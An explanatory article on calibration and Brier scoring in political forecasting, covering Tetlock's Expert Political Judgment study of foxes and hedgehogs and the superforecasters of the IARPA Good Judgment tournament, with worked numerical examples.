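# Calibration in Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment and among the superforecasters of the Good Judgment Project

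## How probability forecasts are scored

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has been measuring calibration in political forecasting since the 1980s and is best known for two studies. For the first, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected probabilities from professional political analysts over two decades and found that they knew less about the future than they thought. For the second, the Good Judgment Project, he worked with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others to enter thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament that lasted from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency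 of the US intelligence community, funded the tournament. The top 2% of the volunteers each year became known as superforecasters.

### Predictions that nobody could check

In 1984, when Tetlock had just received tenure at Berkeley, Americans were arguing bitterly about the Soviet Union. He recalled the debate in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, an interview at an effective altruism conference. Liberals feared that the Reagan administration would push Moscow back towards Stalinism or into a nuclear war. Conservatives thought that the West could contain the Soviet system but that it would never change. When Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, he began reforms that neither side had expected. Both sides easily explained them afterwards, with conservatives crediting American pressure and liberals saying that a crumbling economy would have forced the change anyway.

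Neither side had to give anything up, partly because political commentators tend to say only that something "could" or "might" happen. Tetlock (2015) says in *Edge Master Class 2015* that people who hear those words in isolation take them to mean anything from about a 10% to about an 85% chance. A commentator who uses them can therefore claim credit if the event happens and point to the hedge if it does not.

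Vague wording also causes misunderstandings inside governments. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, recount the example of the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US joint chiefs of staff put the plan's chance of success at roughly 30%, but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". Kennedy reportedly took this to mean a higher probability than they intended.

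No one kept records of forecasters' accuracy, either. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner remark that a baseball manager would not hire a player without checking his statistics, while governments and companies pay for forecasts without asking how accurate the forecaster's earlier ones were.

Tetlock had people give a probability that a defined outcome would happen by a fixed date. He also wanted questions to pass what he calls the clairvoyance test, which requires that someone who could see the future perfectly be able to answer yes or no without asking what the question meant. "Will there be a significant outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China in 2012?" fails the test because "significant" is undefined, so the tournament's organisers defined it as at least 20 infections and five casualties. A question is resolved once its outcome is known, and forecasts on it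 can then be scored.

### Why a single forecast proves little

A single event can refute a probability forecast outright only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. To show how badly people read probabilities, Tetlock supposes that in 2012 the polling analyst Nate Silver had given Barack Obama an 80% chance of re-election and Mitt Romney had won. Silver's critics would have called him a fraud, but an 80% forecast leaves a 20% chance of the other result. The upset would have been a reason to trust him only somewhat less.

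A large enough set of forecasts can show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If someone's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time in the long run, six or fewer out of ten will still come true about one time in eight, through bad luck alone. Sixty or fewer out of a hundred will almost never come true. So a record of 60 out of 100 is strong evidence of poor calibration, while a record of 6 out of 10 is weak evidence.

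Whatever a probability for a unique event may mean philosophically, one can count how many of the events given an 80% probability took place. This greatly weakens the objection, raised by some scholars, that political events are unique and have no probabilities in the sense that dice do. Others object that good judgment is too much a matter of opinion to measure. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock partly agrees, because arguments over past policy depend on what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can rerun history to find out. He therefore put many questions to many experts and applied one rule to all the answers, hoping that the excuses peculiar to each case would cancel out.

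### Calibration curves and what they leave out

To draw a calibration curve, an analyst sorts forecasts into bins by stated probability and plots one point per bin, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of forecasts that came true on the vertical axis. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) plots calibration curves only from 50% to 100%, because they show a forecaster's confidence in whichever outcome he or she thought more likely. A 20% chance that a president will fall is plotted as an 80% chance that the president will stay. A point at 90% across and 75% up means that three-quarters of the forecasts made with 90% confidence were right. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, meaning that average confidence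 exceeds the share of forecasts that prove correct, and points above it show underconfidence. On a curve that runs from 0% to 100%, overconfidence appears as a line flatter than the diagonal, because events given a 5% chance happen more than 5% of the time and events given a 95% chance happen less than 95% of the time. A point based on only ten forecasts can be far off by chance, so the number of forecasts behind each point matters.

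Good calibration is easier to come by than it sounds. A weather forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days can announce a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated over the year. That 30% is the base rate, how often events of a given kind happen, and it makes a sensible starting estimate. But nobody could use the forecast to decide when to carry an umbrella. What is missing is discrimination, the degree to which a forecaster's probabilities separate the events that happen from the events that do not. (The Good Judgment papers call it "resolution".)

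### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a meteorological journal in 1950, is the usual way to combine the two qualities in one number. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst score, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

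The Good Judgment papers use a scale from 0 to 2. They add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so the error on a yes-or-no question counts twice, once for "yes" and once for "no". The same 90% forecast then scores 0.02 if right and 1.62 if wrong, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.50. This version can also score questions with three or more answers, such as which candidate will win an election. The two scales often cause confusion, because a score of 0.20 is only a little better than always forecasting 50% on the first scale but much better on the second.

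Squaring the error matters because it makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, one under which forecasters expect their best score by reporting what they truly believe. Say that a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and reports *p*. On the 0 to 1 scale the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the reported probability, and the term before it is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70%, 0.25 from reporting 50%, and 0.30 from reporting 100%. If the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without the square, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%, and so would expect a better (lower) score from exaggerating.

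Other proper scoring rules differ mainly in how heavily they penalize extreme mistakes. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast of 100% for something that does not happen receives an infinite penalty. The spherical rule is milder than the Brier score. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues repeated their main analyses with both rules and reached the same results.

A Brier score can also be taken apart. In words, it equals calibration error, minus discrimination, plus the variability of the outcomes. A footnote in Mellers and colleagues gives the formula:

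Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Here N is the total number of forecasts, and k labels a category of forecasts that state the same probability, such as 80%. In category k, nₖ is the number of forecasts, fₖ is the stated probability, and ōₖ is the share of events that happened. The overall base rate, ō, is the share of events that happened across all categories. Σ means summing over the categories.

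The first term is the calibration error, the squared gap between the probability the forecaster gave and how often the events happened, averaged over all the forecasts. The second is discrimination, which grows as the event rates in the categories differ more from the overall base rate. It is subtracted because more discrimination improves the score. The third term depends only on the events and equals the score of someone who always forecasts the base rate. In this form, the formula gives scores from 0 to 1. For yes-or-no questions, doubling each term converts the score to the scale the paper uses for its own results.

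### Three forecasters and twenty questions

Suppose forecasters answer 20 yes-or-no questions in two groups of ten. Eight of the events happen in the first group and two in the second. The overall base rate is 50%, so the variability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for every forecaster.

Forecaster A says 80% for each question in the first group and 20% for each in the second. In the first group, the eight events that happen score 0.04 each and the two that do not score 0.64 each, for a total of 1.60 over ten questions and an average of 0.16. The second group also averages 0.16, because two events happen and eight do not. Forecaster B says 50% for every question. Forecaster C sorts the questions as A does but says 95% and 5%.

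| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Variability | Score (0 to 1) | Score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| B: 50% throughout | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C: 95% and 5% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 | 0.365 |

B's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless. C discriminates as well as A, but overconfidence adds a penalty of 0.0225, the square of the gap between 95% and 80%. Almost all of C's score comes from the two surprises in each group, which scored 0.9025 each.

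C is still a much better adviser than B. Anyone who knew C's record could read each 95% as 80% and each 5% as 20%, and so recover A's forecasts exactly. No such correction would make B's forecasts informative. Even if C had forecast 100% and 0% instead, C's score would have been 0.20, still better than B's, though the logarithmic rule would have imposed an infinite penalty for any wrong forecast.

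The three components need more careful interpretation than the total score. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that the formula was made for repeated questions of one kind, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. When the questions range from elections to share prices, the "base rate" depends on which answer the question-writer treated as the event. If the second group of the 20 questions is reworded to ask whether each event will *fail* to happen, the answer becomes yes for eight out of ten in both groups, and A's forecast becomes 80% throughout. A's score is still 0.16, but discrimination drops from 0.09 to zero and variability from 0.25 to 0.16. B, still at 50%, now has a calibration error of 0.09. The components change even though both forecasters have the same knowledge and total scores as before.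 The formula also requires grouping forecasts of equal value, so analysts usually have to round them first, which slightly changes the components.

### When two scores can be compared

The biggest problem with total scores is that some questions are easier than others. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues give the example of rain, which is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson because Philadelphia's weather is more variable. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in one city and 10% in another. Forecasters who always forecast the base rate will score 0.21 in the first city and 0.09 in the second, on the 0 to 1 scale. The forecaster in the second city beats forecaster A without being able to tell which days are more likely to have rain. Difficulty also varies in ways that base rates don't capture. *An IRT forecasting model* notes that a given probability earns the same score on a match between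 a league's best and worst teams as on a match between equals.

The cleanest solution is to compare people only on the same questions. That was hard to do in the tournament because volunteers chose which questions to answer and could improve their averages by choosing easy ones. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, therefore standardised the scores within each question, which measures how a forecaster did relative to the others who answered it. Standardised scores are fairer, but they don't measure how close anyone came to the truth. For that, they used a benchmark for the raw scores, which run from 0 to 2. Spreading the probability equally over all the possible answers would have scored 0.53, slightly above 0.50 because some questions had more than two answers.

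The problem currently affects comparisons between people and machines. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes ForecastBench, a project that ranks AI systems against superforecasters. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while the AI systems are now answering different ones. The project's team adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

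A forecaster's score also depends on how forecasts made at different times are counted. A question may stay open for months, and it usually gets easier as the deadline approaches. Suppose a forecaster says 50% on the first day of a 100-day question and raises this to 90% on day 91, and the event happens on day 100. On the 0 to 1 scale, the last forecast alone scores 0.01, and the average of the two forecasts' scores is 0.13. If each forecast stands until the next one replaces it and every day counts equally, the score is 0.226, because the forecaster spent 90 days at 50%.

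IARPA scored forecasts for every day of a question, averaged the daily scores within each question, and then averaged across questions. Merkle and Hartman explain that this kept long questions from outweighing short ones. The method rewards people who reach the right answer early, and its scores cannot be compared with scores that use only final forecasts. The difference between the two kinds of score can be larger than the differences between groups of forecasters. In the tournament's first year, on questions open for at least a month, untrained volunteers who worked alone averaged 0.44 in the first week and 0.31 in the last, on the 0 to 2 scale. Teams trained in probability, the most accurate group that year, averaged 0.35 in their first week.

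## The 2005 study of political experts

For *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They included political scientists, economists, journalists and intelligence analysts. Most had doctorates, and they averaged 12 years of experience. They began forecasting in the 1980s, and Tetlock could score most of their forecasts by 2003.

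### The questions

Most questions offered three possible outcomes, often more, less or about the same of something. Jason Collins, in his review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the three, so seven points meant a 70% chance. Experts usually forecast one, three or five years ahead. They answered some questions in their own field and others outside it, where Tetlock called them "dilettantes", though they were still well-informed professionals.

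Sources differ widely on the number of forecasts. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) gives about 28,000, and *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2014) gives about 29,000, but a review of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* gives 82,361. The larger figure probably counts every probability separately. A question with three possible outcomes produces three probabilities, and a third of 82,361 is about 27,450. If some questions had only two outcomes, the number of questions would be a little higher, which fits the other two figures.

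### Chimps, students and statistical models

An accuracy score means little without a comparison, so Tetlock also scored several other ways of forecasting on the same kinds of question. The table combines results from Collins, Gardner and Tetlock, and Steve LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*.

| Standard of comparison | How it works | How the average expert did |
|---|---|---|
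| "Dart-throwing chimp" | Gives every outcome the same probability | Slightly better |
| Undergraduates at Berkeley | Forecast after a short briefing | Much better |
| Dilettantes | Professionals forecasting outside their field | About the same |
| Base rates and simple extrapolation | Assume that past frequencies or recent trends will continue | Slightly worse overall, though better than some of the rules |
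| Formal statistical models | Estimate how each variable depends on its own past and on other variables | Much worse |

The chimp, which always gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third, is hard to beat because it is perfectly calibrated. Exactly one of the three outcomes happens each time, so the outcomes it rates at one third happen a third of the time. Experts could at best equal the chimp on calibration. They could beat it overall only if they gained more from discrimination than they lost through overconfidence.

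Suppose an expert picks the right outcome out of three 60% of the time. On the 0 to 2 scale, the chimp scores 0.67. If the expert gives the favoured outcome 60% and the others 20% each, the expert's average score is 0.56. With 80% on the favoured outcome it is 0.62, and with 90% it is 0.70, which is worse than the chimp's score despite the expert's considerable knowledge of politics.

Tetlock's experts made this kind of mistake. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance still happened. They also overestimated the probability that the status quo would change, more so in their own fields than outside them. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he named overconfidence as his main finding. LeCompte adds that the more overconfident forecasters tended to be more prominent in the media.

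Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) notes that people often cite the study as showing that top pundits are no more accurate than the chimp. That is roughly right about the average, but the students, who were the least expert group, did worst by far. The study therefore doesn't show that experts are useless or that ordinary people may as well trust their own hunches. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) also reject the popular summary in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They say that experts had trouble beating dilettantes and base rates, which is different from doing no better than chance.

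Individual accuracy also varied widely around the average. LeCompte reports that people who did better on short-range questions also did better on long-range ones and on questions outside their field. The differences would not have carried over if they had been due to luck.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock found that style of thinking distinguished the better forecasters, while political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information made little difference. He called the two styles hedgehog and fox, borrowing the names from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had taken them from a line of Greek poetry: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs apply one big idea everywhere, while foxes draw on many partial ideas and doubt that any of them explains everything.

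Tetlock placed the experts on the hedgehog-fox scale using a questionnaire about how they reasoned. It asked, for example, whether politics is more like a clock or a cloud, and whether they could usually see how both sides in a conflict might be right. The scale is continuous, so most people are partly hedgehog and partly fox. The two groups also explained their forecasts differently. Hedgehogs more often said "moreover" and called things certain or impossible, while foxes more often said "however" and "maybe".

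Foxes had better calibration and better discrimination than hedgehogs, so caution alone doesn't explain their advantage. According to Gardner and Tetlock, the hedgehogs as a group did clearly worse than random guessing, while the foxes did better than random guessing and sometimes better than the extrapolation rules, though not by much. Even the foxes did much worse than the formal models.

The worst forecasts came from hedgehogs making long-range predictions in their own field. The Long Now Foundation (2007), summarising a talk by Tetlock, reports that they did worse than dilettantes who only followed the news. LeCompte's explanation is that hedgehogs become less flexible as they learn more, and that their errors grow the further ahead they project a rigid view. Hedgehogs also expected more change than foxes did, some for the better and others for the worse.

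The hedgehogs erred in different directions, so averaging their forecasts largely cancelled out their mistakes. Collins reports that the hedgehogs' average was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, and about as accurate as the foxes' average. The foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Each fox already does some of this averaging by weighing conflicting ideas, so averaging a group of foxes adds less.

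### Changing one's mind

Tetlock also tested whether experts learned from events. He asked them how likely their own view of a situation was to be right, how likely an outcome would be if that view were right, and how likely it would be if a rival view were right. With these estimates, Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives how much they should change their minds once the outcome is known.

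Take an expert who is 80% sure of a theory. The expert thinks a government has a 90% chance of surviving if the theory is right, and a 40% chance if the rival theory is right. The government falls. That had a 10% chance under the expert's theory and a 60% chance under the rival, so confidence in the theory should drop to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.40.

After their forecasts failed, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule prescribed, and hedgehogs by 19%. If the rule required a drop in confidence from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would drop to about 56% and a typical hedgehog only to about 72%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

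When a forecast came true, the order reversed. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs changed their beliefs by 80% of the prescribed amount and foxes by 60%. Foxes therefore reacted too little to both successes and failures, but about equally to each. Hedgehogs made most of the prescribed change when they were right but little of it when they were wrong, so a mixed record that should have left them in doubt about a theory could make them surer of it.

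Most experts, including foxes, had also left the rival view out of their original forecasts. The expert in the example should have given the government an 80% chance of surviving, the average of 90% and 40% weighted by the chance that each theory is right. Experts almost always gave the probability that assumed their own theory was right, which in this example is 90%.

Experts also misremembered their forecasts, which made it harder for them to learn from their mistakes. When asked later what they had predicted, they recalled giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had, and they recalled their rivals' forecasts as less accurate than they were. Hedgehogs showed more of this hindsight bias than foxes.

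Experts who did remember their failed forecasts made excuses for them. They said that the conditions for the forecast had not been met, that something unforeseeable had intervened, or that the predicted event had almost happened or would happen later. They also said that politics was unpredictable anyway, that they had just been unlucky, or that they had made "the right mistake" by erring on the safe side. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock finds the same excuses among supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, some of whom said that the weapons would still turn up and others that overestimating Saddam Hussein had been prudent. Any of these excuses may be true in a given case, but the experts' selective use of them suggests bias. They said that their own failed predictions had nearly come true, but almost never excused a rival on the same ground.

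### The scenario exercises

Tetlock tried a scenario exercise on his experts, and it worsened the foxes' forecasts most. Governments and companies run these exercises to get people to imagine more possibilities, which might be expected to help if closed-mindedness makes people worse forecasters.

In one exercise, at about the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. He then split the possibilities into detailed scenarios, with different combinations of election results, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of bitterness. The probabilities now added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes.

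A detailed scenario can seem more likely than the broader event it is an example of. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock give the example of people rating a dam collapse that drowns many Californians as more likely than a mass drowning in California from any cause. Foxes could imagine how each scenario might happen, so they gave some probability to all of them.

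In exercises of this kind, people usually finish by scaling their probabilities down until they add up to 1. Hedgehogs then tended to return to their first forecasts. Foxes' forecasts still reflected part of what they had imagined, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited, so it does not show that scenario planning always does harm. Imagining how past events might have gone otherwise did reduce experts' hindsight bias, making their memories of their own forecasts somewhat more accurate.

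### The case for the hedgehogs

In one chapter of the book, Tetlock considered defences that hedgehogs might offer, and changed the scoring to see whether any of them would eliminate the difference between their scores and those of the foxes.

Foxes still outperformed hedgehogs after Tetlock adjusted their scores for the difficulty of the questions, although the adjustment helped both groups. The gap also remained when he tried different penalties for false alarms and misses, in case hedgehogs would rather predict ten wars that never come than miss one that does. Letting experts dispute whether an event had really happened did not close the gap either, since foxes and hedgehogs did so about equally often.

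Giving partial credit for forecasts that had "almost" come true helped hedgehogs more than foxes, because hedgehogs had more failures to excuse. But their scores matched the foxes' only when Tetlock made the credit implausibly large. Some hedgehogs said that the study had been too short and that they would eventually be proved right about the major trends. A few may be right, but most must be wrong because they believed in conflicting trends.

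Gardner and Tetlock take one defence of hedgehogs more seriously. Hedgehogs make bolder forecasts, so when something very surprising happens, one of them has usually predicted it, but they also raise many false alarms. LeCompte reports that no reasonable bonus for bold successes made up for the failures, but what counts as reasonable depends on how much a warning is worth. Someone who wants to hear of every possible disaster may sensibly listen to several hedgehogs without taking their probabilities at face value.

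The economist John Cochrane proposed another defence of hedgehogs, that they understand causes and would do better at conditional forecasts, such as what will follow if a government adopts a policy. Gardner and Tetlock reply that this is possible but very hard to test, because a policy seldom takes exactly the form the forecaster had in mind, so the forecaster can say the condition was never met. They also see no evidence that experts judge conditional outcomes better than other outcomes.

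### Objections to the design

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, says the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Tetlock avoided questions that any specialist could answer, and so left out much of what experts know and others do not. The three answers he offered for each question were also all sensible, so a chimp choosing at random could not, as Collins points out, predict growth of a million per cent.

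Caplan's objection is a good reason not to use the study as a measure of what expertise is worth in general. It is a weaker defense of the experts in the other comparisons, because dilettantes and extrapolation rules were tested on the same sort of questions and the experts did not beat them. Collins suggests, as a partial excuse, that the experts had nothing at stake in the survey and probably answered many questions without much thought.

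In *Judging Judgment* (2010), part of a *Critical Review* symposium on the book, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita accepts the results but thinks that Tetlock chose the wrong experts. Tetlock picked people for their knowledge of a particular country or subject, such as China, when someone who had studied bargaining and strategy in general might predict Chinese policy better. Bueno de Mesquita argues that few political scientists worked that way, so theory-driven forecasting had hardly been tested fairly. He adds that game-theory models, including his own, had produced hundreds of forecasts that were published before the outcomes were known, and that these had often been more accurate than forecasts from rival methods.

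Tetlock wanted such models to compete openly against other methods. In their 2011 reply, he and Gardner ask for a neutral judge, public data and scoring rules fixed in advance. They also note that these models start from information supplied by experts. Beating 80% of those experts would prove little, because the average of their forecasts often does the same. A model has to beat that average to show that the theory adds anything. They agree that the best method may combine the two styles. Tetlock's own results are consistent with that possibility, since formal models had done better than both foxes and hedgehogs.

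### Looking 25 years ahead

Accuracy in the main study fell as forecasts extended further into the future, at rates that varied by subject. The study's forecasts went only five years ahead, so it could not show that longer forecasts are futile. Tetlock also asked a few participants some longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997, and he and his colleagues scored the answers in the 2023 paper, once 25 years had passed.

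The 1988 group had 13 forecasters, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons. The 1997 group had 34, including 11 nuclear specialists and nine specialists in border disputes and secession. Both groups judged whether each of about 20 countries would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, spending about a minute on each country. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

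The specialists did clearly better on nuclear weapons. Their Brier score, averaged over the three horizons, was 0.034 on the 0 to 1 scale, against 0.057 for the others. They also beat a rule that always forecast the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. Both groups were well calibrated, and almost all of the difference was in discrimination, where the specialists scored 0.046 and the others 0.023. Over 25 years, the specialists gave Pakistan, North Korea and India, the three countries that later declared and tested nuclear weapons, chances of 71% to 75%, while the others gave them 51% to 54%.

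On borders, specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for the other forecasters. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators by Tetlock and colleagues, compares how fast accuracy declined. Its measure of discrimination is the chance that an event that happened had received a higher probability than one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. From 5-year to 25-year forecasts, nuclear specialists slipped only from 0.98 to 0.97, and the other forecasters on nuclear questions from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that the two topics differ because countries need much the same things to build a bomb, and a specialist can learn what they are, whereas borders change for many different local reasons.

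These results rest on very few events. According to the reply, a government that acted whenever specialists' five-year forecasts reached 30% would have caught 82% of cases, with 4% false alarms. But Pakistan, in 1998, was the only country on the lists to go nuclear within five years of a forecast. Nine of the 11 specialists being right about Pakistan would give that 82%. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and they warn against drawing broad conclusions.

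Tetlock and colleagues also asked how the scores would look if history had gone differently. The specialists had given Iran a 52% chance of going nuclear within 25 years, and would have kept their lead if it had. In 1997 they put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, while the others put it at 13%. No nuclear war came, so the specialists have the better score, but if one had broken out by 2007, their score would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. The researchers therefore recommend scoring forecasts of catastrophes with the harsher logarithmic rule.

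## The IARPA tournament and the superforecasters, 2011 to 2015

The experts in Tetlock's first study had no training in probability, little practice and no prompt feedback on their forecasts. From 2011, a tournament run by IARPA let Tetlock and Mellers provide all three and test whether people forecast better. A National Academy of Sciences report had just urged intelligence agencies to track their analysts' accuracy, and IARPA responded with a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE).

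Five university-based groups competed. Each recruited its own forecasters, combined their answers as it saw fit, and sent IARPA a probability for every open question every day. IARPA chose the questions and wanted them to matter to US policy, to have unambiguous answers and, in most cases, to resolve within a year. It left out questions where the event looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely, since these were too easy. One question asked whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope, and another asked who would win Taiwan's presidential election in January 2012.

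After two years the Good Judgment Project was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups, according to Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. The project made its official forecasts by averaging its volunteers' forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. An algorithm then "extremized" each average by moving it towards 0% or 100%, because people who each have part of the evidence are less confident than someone with all of it would be.

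The volunteers were amateurs but not typical members of the public. They came through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate education. They averaged 2.10 on a three-question test of whether people can resist an obvious but wrong answer, about the same as MIT students. Good Judgment paid them $150 for the first year if they answered at least 25 questions, regardless of their accuracy.

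### Training and teams

In the first year, Good Judgment randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine groups. Three groups received no training, three received training in probability, and three received training in scenarios. Within each set of three, members of one group worked alone, members of another worked alone but could see how other people's forecasts were distributed, and members of the third worked in online teams. Another 653 volunteers traded in prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast.

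The training took about 45 minutes. In the probability version, volunteers learned to start from base rates, average several estimates, use statistical models where they existed, and watch for overconfidence. In the scenario version, they learned to imagine more possible futures, but also to avoid giving probabilities that add up to more than 1, as Tetlock's foxes had done in his scenario exercises.

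Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found that both kinds of training improved accuracy, and that probability training helped more. The benefit lasted the whole forecasting year of eight to ten months. Teams did better than people who could only see others' forecasts, who in turn did better than people who had no contact with other forecasters. Because Good Judgment assigned volunteers at random, the differences can't have come from keener or cleverer people choosing to join teams.

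Moore and colleagues measured calibration using almost 500,000 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years. They left out the superforecasters. On average, the volunteers were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and that outcome happened 63.3% of the time. People working alone were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points without training and 2.0 with it. In teams, the figures were 2.8 and 0.7. Training reduced overconfidence mainly by lowering confidence, and teamwork did so mainly by making people right more often.

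The exception to this good record was forecasts of 100%, which made up 7.8% of the volunteers' forecasts and were right only 84% of the time. Forecasts of 95% did better and were right 90% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, someone who claims certainty and is right 84% of the time will average 0.32 on the 0 to 2 Brier scale, while saying 84% would lower the average to 0.27. In the first two years, according to Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, forecasts of 100% made early in the period a question was open were right only about 70% of the time. Many of the people who made them never revised them.

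Moore and colleagues put the overconfidence of the experts in Tetlock's 2005 study at 12 points on average, over 20 points for long-range forecasts in their own fields, and about 3 points for short-range forecasts outside their fields. The last figure is the closest match to the tournament, in which volunteers mostly answered short-range questions outside their specialties. Much of the apparent improvement since 2005 may therefore come from asking about the near future.

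It is also unclear how much the feedback helped. Volunteers saw their Brier scores regularly, yet those with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. Even untrained volunteers who worked alone were well calibrated from the start. People who rated themselves as highly expert on a question were hardly more accurate than the rest.

### The elite teams

At the end of the first year, Good Judgment picked its 60 top performers, five from each experimental group including the market traders, and put them in five teams of 12. These were the first superforecasters. Unlike the earlier assignments, this one was not random. Slate Star Codex warns that the "top 2%" is a cut-off the researchers chose, not evidence that forecasters divide naturally into two kinds.

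The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, on the 0 to 2 scale, for questions that were open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

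The superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as trained people working alone were in the last week. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives the correct answer a 55% chance scores 0.40, and one who gives it a 65% chance scores 0.25. In the last week, the trained teams' score corresponds to giving the correct answer about a 72% chance, and the superforecasters' score corresponds to about 81%.

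Superforecasters had better calibration and discrimination than trained members of ordinary teams. But every point on their calibration curve was below the diagonal, so they were still somewhat overconfident.

Discrimination probably accounts for most of the superforecasters' lead over the trained teams, which was 0.09 to 0.15 on the 0 to 2 scale. Probabilities that are always five points off add only 0.005 to a score. For calibration alone to produce a lead of 0.09, the teams' probabilities would have had to be about 21 points off, and their calibration curves show much smaller errors. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues also attribute the superforecasters' accuracy largely to discrimination.

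Some of the measured difference in calibration may be due to chance, which worsens calibration scores more when they are based on fewer forecasts. Superforecasters answered an average of 95 questions each, while members of ordinary teams answered 61.

### Luck, selection and teamwork

Top performers in one year usually do less well the next because some of them were lucky, an effect known as regression to the mean. Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, report that the superforecasters avoided this decline two years in a row. The researchers describe superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created" and offer four explanations for their performance, which they think reinforce one another: cognitive ability and style, skills specific to the task, motivation, and the richer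 environment of the elite teams.

Luck may have played a part in choosing the superforecasters, even though their scores did not regress. They joined elite teams just when regression would have been expected to lower their scores, and any benefit from the teams would have hidden the drop. Individuals also moved in and out of the top group. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status the following year, and notes some regression to the mean.

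Better evidence of lasting skill comes from volunteers who never joined an elite team. Mellers, Stone and colleagues selected the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when each had answered about 15. Over the remaining 174 questions, the early leaders stayed ahead by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. If luck had produced the early scores, the gap would have disappeared.

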